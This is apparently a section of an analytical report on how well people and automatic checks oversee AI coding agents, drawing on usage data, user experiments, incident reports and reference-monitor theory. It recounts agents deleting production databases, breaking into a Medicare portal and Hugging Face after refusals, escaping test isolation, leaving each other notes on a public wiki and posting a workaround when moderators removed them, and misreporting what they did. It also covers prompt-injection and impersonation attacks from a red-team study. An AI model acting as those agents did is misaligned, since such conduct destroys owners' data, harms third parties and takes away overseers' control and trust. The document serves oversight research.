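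Bengio and colleagues consider it impossible for people to approve every action when agents carry out long, complex tasks. They recommend asking people to decide only at certain points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is, and asking for fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of respondents said they already do something close to this. The approach requires something other than a person to decide which actions are risky enough to need approval. At Nuro a small model made that decision, but a sensitive request sent to Slack overnight would still have had to wait until somebody was awake.

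## How well people review agent actions: usage records and an experiment

Anthropic's usage records show that Claude Code users rarely refuse permission prompts. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a model reviewer would take over most of these decisions.

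### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone can't show it, because attentive users would also approve most requests if most were safe. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The small model that an engineer at Nuro used to screen his agent's requests approved about 90% of them, and boredom can't explain that rate. A better test of attention is how many dangerous requests people approve.

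The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because the two figures probably describe rather different groups of users. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone, and some people had switched to auto mode by the summer.

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything they see. But people often have reasons to reject a plan that are unrelated to danger. The plan may be too complicated or solve the wrong problem, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step in one.

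### Prompts that never appear

Many users have written rules that let the agent run commands without prompting them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Anthropic considers this nearly equivalent to allowing any shell command, since a Python program can delete a folder or upload a file just as easily. If both figures are shares of all active users (Anthropic's wording is unclear on this), almost everybody who wrote an allow rule wrote one that removes most of the protection.

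A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but the first choice is much more drastic than the second.

These settings are better evidence than the approval rate because a person has to choose them. People who choose them aren't necessarily careless. Anthropic has suggested skipping prompts inside a container, and 82% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in such an environment. A security manager who relies on permission prompts should still expect that many will never appear.

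### How supervision changes with experience

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range, users went from interrupting about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

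Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. The rise in interventions may also come from harder tasks, which need more human input.

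The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, similarly found that 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

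Watching an agent works well when it goes wrong slowly, but badly when a single step can't be undone. If the report agent emails the revenue figures to the wrong person, nobody can stop the email in time. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, so a person who looks away briefly may miss the rest of the work.

Supervision also seems to become less common as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

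### An experiment with one dangerous prompt

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

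The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, auto mode's model reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The model reviewer blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and allowed one that the tester had refused in only 6.

| | Model reviewer blocked | Model reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check behind the model reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, so human approval added almost nothing in this setting. The model reviewer still missed about one command in nine.

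Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have seen so many. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may simply have been people who click quickly.

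Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised it as dangerous. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in its text but developers in its chart caption, so it isn't clear how much they knew about shell commands. Others may have assumed, correctly, that the command couldn't harm anything in a test environment. A developer with their own unsaved work in the folder has much more reason to read the prompt.

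Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since it published the experiment to justify changing its product. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless requests each side refused in the same sessions. That number matters because a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests on its employees' own work, the model reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it probably didn't score higher just by refusing a lot.

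In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), an outside developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval. He also points to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

The 13.6% figure probably won't hold exactly for developers at work, but it is so far from 89% that the study's weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even if developers protecting their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

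### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how serious the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

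Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

This comparison improves on the experiment by using real projects, but Anthropic counted harm only among sessions the pipeline had already flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 6 in each caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the measured harm rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. The bias could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. To rule out bias in either direction, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode and why, or draw a random sample of all sessions.

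Users also chose their own mode. People who switched to auto mode before it became the default may have had different skills, and may have avoided using it on live databases. Broad allow rules apply in manual sessions, so some of the harmful commands may have run without any prompt. If so, the 6.3% partly measures the effect of those rules rather than how well people review.

The flagged sessions are therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer. They are better evidence that manual approval doesn't always prevent serious damage, since some sessions that used it had such damage.

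### What independent studies found

Independent researchers have also tested people with simulated agents. In the experiment closest to the quarterly report problem, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps show that the request breaks the user's instruction.

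Each volunteer used one of four versions of the permission prompt and made 12 decisions, six of them on malicious requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
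| The same facts, organised around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the screen showed the context and the consequence, but the median decision took about twice as long. They also refused slightly more harmless requests.

The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. Hossain and colleagues call the results exploratory because each version had only 20 volunteers and the analysis wasn't registered in advance.

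People outside the software industry also approve many actions that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

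For another group in Yan's study, a model let eight of the 18 actions through automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Seeing fewer, more relevant requests didn't make people stricter. They approved 46.1% of those seven actions, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18 prompts.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of the people asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome even though they hadn't requested it. No real money or private data was at stake either. Yan also asked participants beforehand what they would want an agent to do. People in the third group, who wrote their own standing rules, approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Perceived control was high in all three groups,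 so it was a poor guide to how much people blocked.

People did much better in both of these studies than in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were malicious, and more than a third of Yan's actions were overreach. Reviewing was also the participants' whole task. A developer who is busy with other work and might see one dangerous request in weeks has less reason to expect one. Anthropic's single swapped prompt was more realistic in that respect, though its testers had less to lose than a developer at work.

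In the controlled study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the fault were often highly confident, and some misread evidence that would have revealed it. The study covers reviewing finished work rather than answering permission prompts, but the same people often do both.

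Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers more careful about reviewing its actions. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, which is not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. It was higher among developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and a difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be reasonable. Still, 21% often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

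Older research on automation makes these findings unsurprising. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automating a task can leave its former operator with the harder task of supervising the machine, and that people get less practice at catching failures as failures become rarer. Wu and colleagues also cite studies which found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, and pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. People also tend to accept what a machine proposes without checking it, which is known as automation bias. Hossain and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make this bias worse unless the explanations also make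 the proposal easier to check.

### How many reviewers a company would need

Careful review also takes time. A company might run 200 agents that each produce 30 permission prompts an hour, or 6,000 in total. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, each hour's prompts take 50 hours to review. The company would need 50 full-time reviewers, or one for every four agents.

All three inputs are assumptions, and the number of reviewers needed is proportional to each. A sandbox or a narrow allow rule that removed half the prompts would halve that number. The figure of 50 assumes that reviewers work every second of the hour. If they spent a quarter of their time on breaks and other tasks, the company would need 67, and it would need three shifts if the agents ran around the clock.

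The experiments provide a rough check on the assumed 30 seconds per review. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or 8 seconds each, which would reduce the staff to about 13 reviewers, but they approved two-fifths of the overreach. With the ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, which implies 27 reviewers, and participants approved 55% of unsafe requests. The study's best version took 33.2 seconds, which implies 55 reviewers. Thirty seconds is therefore a fair assumption for a review that includes the context, and the shorter times went with worse decisions.

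The reviewers would probably get worse as the day went on. At 30 seconds a prompt, each would reach the fiftieth after 25 minutes. By their fiftieth prompt, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of the dangerous commands. Reviewers with no other work might do better than testers who were also trying to finish a coding task, but none of these studies included people who did nothing but approve prompts all day.

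The problem hardly arises on a small scale. At this rate, a developer with one agent spends 15 minutes of each hour on prompts, which is annoying but possible, and a developer with four agents spends the whole hour on them.

### The case for asking less often

People who defend human approval can accept all of this and reply that the prompts come too often, about the wrong things, and with too little information. They would ask for approval rarely, for a whole plan or an irreversible step, and show the reviewer the context. This is close to what Shavit and colleagues recommended in 2023.

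Anthropic's documents support part of this reply. In an earlier engineering post, the company said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and in its August announcement it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its study of agent autonomy, it argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. That advice also suits a company that sells more autonomous agents, but the independent studies give some reason to agree with it.

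Asking only about irreversible steps could greatly reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the company with 200 agents sent 1% of its 6,000 hourly prompts to people, they would have 60 an hour to review. Five reviewers could spend five minutes on each, ten times as long as before with a tenth of the staff. They could then open the attachment, read the earlier steps and call a colleague if something looked odd.

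The saving depends on what the agents do. Nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where developers can undo many changes. A customer service agent spends all day sending messages it can't take back, so a rule about irreversible steps would interrupt it constantly. The rule would also miss the quarterly report agent's first read of the restricted data, because reading changes nothing, but it would catch the email.

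Developers seem to want something like this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Approving a plan could also make a refusal more meaningful. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The person couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

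There is much less evidence that people would review these rarer requests well. Hossain and colleagues' results support showing the context, but their volunteers expected trouble. Support for showing plans rests mainly on the 39% rejection rate, which is weak evidence about danger. Yan's study found no improvement with fewer prompts, but participants still faced ten requests in about two minutes. None of these studies measured what happens when a person sees one well-explained request a day and most requests are harmless. Bainbridge's point about lost practice suggests that seeing requests so rarely could itself make people worse at reviewing them.

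Approving a plan also doesn't control what happens afterwards. An agent could propose a sensible plan for the quarterly report, get approval and then read a web page with planted instructions. The harness would have to compare each later action with the plan and stop the agent if it deviated. An instruction to ask first can't do this, yet *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that some checkpoints in coding agents consist only of such an instruction.

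Selective approval therefore needs an automatic check, either a rule or a model, to select the few requests that a person sees. Any dangerous request that the check classes as routine will run without human review. In the company with 200 agents, the five reviewers would see 60 requests an hour, and only the check would screen the other 5,940.

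## What incident reports show

Incident reports cover cases where neither a person nor an automatic check stopped a harmful action. Two well-known incidents, at PocketOS in 2026 and on Replit in 2025, happened to customers using coding agents. Three others, including the breach of an Australian Medicare portal and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, arose in AI laboratories' own tests. Laboratories test unreleased models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions and sometimes on hacking tasks, so their incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents would cause such incidents.

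### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the incident went like this:

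1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It looked for another and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task.
3. It used the token to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
4. Within nine seconds, Railway's system deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Cursor and PocketOS had both given it written safety rules, including one against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Written instructions can't block an action, and this rule didn't cover the deletion, which went through Railway's API rather than git. A policy engine that applied the rule literally would also have allowed the deletion.

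According to IT Brew, Crane claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. In his own post, Crane instead describes a lack of confirmation on Railway's side, where the API required only a valid token. He doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running shell commands. If he had, either someone approved the command or an allow rule covered it; otherwise, nothing between the agent and Railway could have blocked it.

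Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, which it wrote when he asked for an explanation. The command itself is much better evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of what led to its earlier output.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been limited. Crane created it to manage web domains and says Railway neither warned him that it could also delete data nor gave him a way to limit it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but none limited to one kind of operation. A token limited to the staging environment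 would have protected production, but one for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds, so detecting it quickly didn't prevent it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that couldn't find their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

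Railway then changed its API to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. According to Railway (2026), "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can no longer destroy data with a single request. The delay protects customers whichever agent they use, and it doesn't depend on anybody recognising a dangerous command. Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

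### Replit

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier on Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent. Instructions again failed to stop the agent, which deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He complained that the agent "ignores all orders", according to Fortune (2025).

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced new safeguards.

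In both cases the customer got the data back because a copy had survived, not because anyone stopped the agent. For deletions, a reliable way to undo the action can matter as much as a check beforehand. It would not help with the leak of the quarterly report, which nobody can undo.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

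The portal's access control refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got in through a flaw in the old system that let its public interface carry out instructions it should have rejected. OpenAI said the agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

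The response was slow on both sides:

- **19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time (18 June in the United States):** the agent breaches the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of past evaluation and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs.
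- **11 September:** the agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

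OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he said the delay was because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first.

OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately and to monitor models more closely during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It is also reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025. This search of past logs covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The Australian government asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

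### Hugging Face and Google

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, resulted from a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model to complete ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a statement quoted by Paubox, OpenAI said the models seemed "hyperfocused" on solving it.

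The main control, an isolated test environment, failed. Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. In the Reuters report, which Republic World carried as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, unnamed sources said that the agent first tried to break out around 9 July and that OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face published a blog post on 16 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were.

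According to CyberScoop's description of OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in separate test environments started leaving notes for one another in an internal package service they could all reach. An internal team noticed the notes, so OpenAI had some warning. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get onto the public internet. The isolation had therefore failed well before July, both between the test environments and between them and the internet.

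In late July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had also used publicly exposed credentials to access accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). The attack prompted the wider review of past runs that uncovered the Medicare breach.

Google had a simpler isolation failure in May. Its Gemini model was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The domain name used for that company belonged to a real company, and somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. Gemini accessed the systems of three real companies. This account comes from a newsletter, AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, which reports that Google disclosed the incident on 18 September.

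### How long the actions went unnoticed

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) is an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor about new response guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It reports delays in three laboratory incidents: a breach went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and Google took about four months to confirm its incident.

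The figure of 84 days is almost exact. It counts from 18 June, the US date of the Medicare breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the gap was just under 83 days. But OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so it went unnoticed for about eight weeks at most, and OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell anybody. AI Central wrongly says that OpenAI waited three months after detecting the breach.

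Google's figure of four months is plausible, since any date in May is 110 to 140 days before 18 September. That interval includes the time Google spent investigating after it noticed. No comparable official dates support the 72-day figure, which remains Parnes's claim.

The Hugging Face breach was much shorter. The blog post came five days after the intrusion began, and the two companies first discussed the breach about nine days after it began. Hugging Face noticed before the operator did, perhaps because its own security staff were protecting the systems under attack.

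Outsiders also found that OpenAI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits, according to researchers cited by Fortune (2026). The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others.

These delays call for different controls. At PocketOS, only a check before the action could have prevented the deletion, because nobody can intervene in nine seconds. An alert would have been more useful at OpenAI, where activity continued for days or weeks, but only if somebody had read it. In the Medicare case, neither the laboratory nor the government had a working alert.

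### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Researchers can learn more from a failure when they can see everything the agent did. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and long-term memory, and ran each on an isolated virtual machine. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had unrestricted shell access and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

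One of the paper's eleven main case studies is mostly about two agents successfully helping each other download research papers, though all eleven are sometimes described as failures. The paper also describes five attempts that the agents resisted, for example by refusing to forge the sender of an email.

In one failure, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent that belonged to someone else, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up and did so after getting confirmation. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

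The agent asked for permission before acting, which was an approval step in a sense, but it asked someone without the authority to grant it. A permission prompt protects the owner only if the harness sends it to someone with that authority.

Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed it when asked for the full email containing it. A simple content filter on outgoing messages would probably have caught the number. One agent obeyed an impostor who had taken the owner's display name, although the same agent had spotted the trick in a channel where it could see the earlier conversation. The harness didn't tie the owner's authority to a fixed account.

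The nine-day loop began when a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to see whether they could trap agents in endless conversation. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or very roughly 45,000 words, which is a modest amount of text for that period. An earlier loop that had alarmed an owner turned out to involve a person who stepped in every few messages to keep it going.

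One agent, asked to monitor a file, started two background programs with no stopping condition, then reported that the setup was complete. A running-time limit in the harness would have ended both programs.

The study is a poor test of agents running unattended. People started most of the actions, and the scheduling features that let agents act alone often failed. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers tried the impersonation attack without success before one found a version that worked, and the paper doesn't record every failed attempt.

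### What caused the incidents

Most incidents had more than one cause. An empty cell means that the cause played no clear part in the published account.

| Incident | Excessive permissions | Misread or ignored instructions | Misconfigured isolation | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Token covered the whole account | Agent deleted data nobody had asked it to delete | Agent working in staging could reach production | |
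| Replit | Agent could delete the database | Agent did not follow orders | | |
| Medicare portal | | Agent carried on after refusals | | |
| Hugging Face | | Agent pursued the benchmark outside the test | Test agents could reach the internet | |
| Google | | Agent attacked real companies in an exercise | Test environment was online | |
| Live laboratory | Unrestricted shell access | Agent reset email to remove one message | | Impersonation and planted instructions |

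Excessive permissions explain the size of the loss at PocketOS better than anything the model did, because a mistaken deletion request is harmless if the token can't delete anything. Inadequate isolation similarly explains Google's incident better than Gemini's behavior does, since Gemini was doing what the exercise asked and the evaluators had connected it to the wrong targets.

The Medicare breach doesn't fit any of the four causes well. The agent had a legitimate reason to use the web, knew roughly what it was looking for, and wasn't under attack. It had apparently been told to get information, but not what to do when a website refused to provide it. "Misread instructions" is the closest cause, but the agent may have read the task correctly and pursued it too far. OpenAI's description of the models in the Hugging Face test suggests the same problem.

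Only the laboratory study involved hostile input, which the researchers supplied. The five real incidents reportedly involved no prompt injection, so a defence against planted text would not have prevented them. Prompt injection may be more common than these incidents suggest, because successful attackers have good reason to stay quiet, and a company that finds a leak may not be able to trace it to text on a web page.

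### What case reports cannot show

None of these reports includes the count of uneventful runs needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI comes closest, having reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The rate these figures suggest, less than one affected organisation per ten million runs, means very little because many of the runs may have had no internet access, several runs could have affected the same organisation, and the review was still going on.

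Disclosure is also selective. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. The ledger can't include incidents that companies kept private or never noticed. The PocketOS incident became famous because the company's founder wrote about it at length, but a customer who can restore a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

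The public record contains errors too. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours was how long Crane had waited to hear whether Railway could recover the data. IT Brew wrongly dates the same incident to May. Official accounts can change as well. Marles first described the agents' contact with three other Australian websites as entirely normal, but by October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, some of it non-public.

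No report can establish whether a standard runtime mechanism would have prevented these losses. At PocketOS, a shared point of enforcement would have helped only if somebody had also written a rule that covered requests to Railway, and the rule they wrote was about git. A narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have limited the damage without any standard for agents.

The laboratory incidents support that conclusion even less. OpenAI controlled the model and the test environment, so it could have put its own check in front of every action without waiting for the industry to agree on one. Such a check might have paused the Medicare agent after the portal refused it several times. But websites often refuse agents' requests, and pausing for review after every refusal would also have stopped a lot of harmless research.

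## What a runtime check can and cannot enforce in theory

A check can fail because somebody wrote the wrong rule, as at PocketOS, or because no check of its kind could have enforced the right one. Computer scientists have studied the second problem since the 1970s. Their work shows why a check can enforce "no external email after reading restricted records" but not some other rules that sound just as simple.

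### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's plan for making this safe. The panel worried most about a legitimate user who writes and runs hostile programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

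- Every attempt passes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the operating system worked outside that limit when it handled the program's input and output. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

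An agent that can write and run code is in the same position as the panel's hostile user. The model itself doesn't have to be malicious, because an attacker can plant instructions on a web page that the agent reads.

The first condition is hard to meet because such an agent can do the same thing in many ways. A script that contacts a mail server directly bypasses a check around the email tool, so the developer has to add a second check in the operating system or at the network boundary, which the script's requests must pass through. Codex's sandbox is one such check.

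To meet the second condition, the developer has to keep the rules and the monitor's records out of the agent's reach. The email hook described earlier searches the session transcript for restricted queries, so an agent that could delete lines from the transcript could make the hook allow the email. Kaptein and colleagues suggest computing a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition at the start of each task and comparing it with the registered one. This would catch a prompt or tool that had changed since registration, but not a change the agent made during the task.

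A model reviewer can't meet the third condition, because nobody can analyse how a large language model will respond to every possible input. A short written rule is much easier to verify, but the software around it may not be. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor, built mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, for agents that run shell commands. Its designers can prove mathematically that a policy has certain properties. The protection still depends on the operating system's kernel, the network proxy and the software that interprets each command, and the paper leaves attacks on the kernel out of scope.

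Anderson thought that even the computers of 1972 could safely run a query system if its users could only submit queries and couldn't write programs. The same restriction would help with agents, because a report agent with database, chart and email tools but no shell has far fewer routes to check.

The reference monitor also depends on the system correctly identifying the user. In the live laboratory study, one agent obeyed an impostor who had copied its owner's display name. Even a perfect monitor would have applied the owner's permissions to the impostor's requests.

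### Rules that a monitor can enforce

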